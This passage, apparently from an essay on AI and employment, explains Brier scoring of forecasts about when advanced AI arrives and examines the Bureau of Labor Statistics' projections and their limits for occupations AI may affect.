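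Because the authors gave probabilities, their forecasts can be scored with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. If such AI arrives by the deadline, an author who said 65 percent scores 0.12 and one who said 35 percent scores 0.42. If it does not, the scores are reversed. A deliberate slowdown would void the forecast, much as the Second World War voided Keynes's, so someone should decide in advance how large a slowdown counts. Even a correct forecast would leave the effect on jobs open, because it does not cover how quickly employers would adopt such AI.

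The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) contains the newest official figures. They are not evidence against future mass unemployment, because the Bureau assumes full employment in the final year, as it did for 1975. The Bureau wrote of its previous projections that its methods are "not designed to account for rapid change". If AI develops slowly, the projected total should be nearly right, as the total for 1975 was, but the projection does not include an estimate of how likely slow development is.

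The occupational figures are more informative about AI. For 2024 to 2034, the Bureau projected that office and administrative jobs would fall by 3.9 percent and customer service jobs by 5.5 percent, while computer and mathematical jobs would grow by 10.1 percent. These are small declines for the work that AI does best. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* defends this caution with the example of truck drivers, whom the Bureau rightly did not expect self-driving vehicles to replace in the 2010s. It also reports that the Bureau expected digital cameras to reduce the number of workers who developed photographs and projected a fall of 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014, but the number fell by 67 percent.
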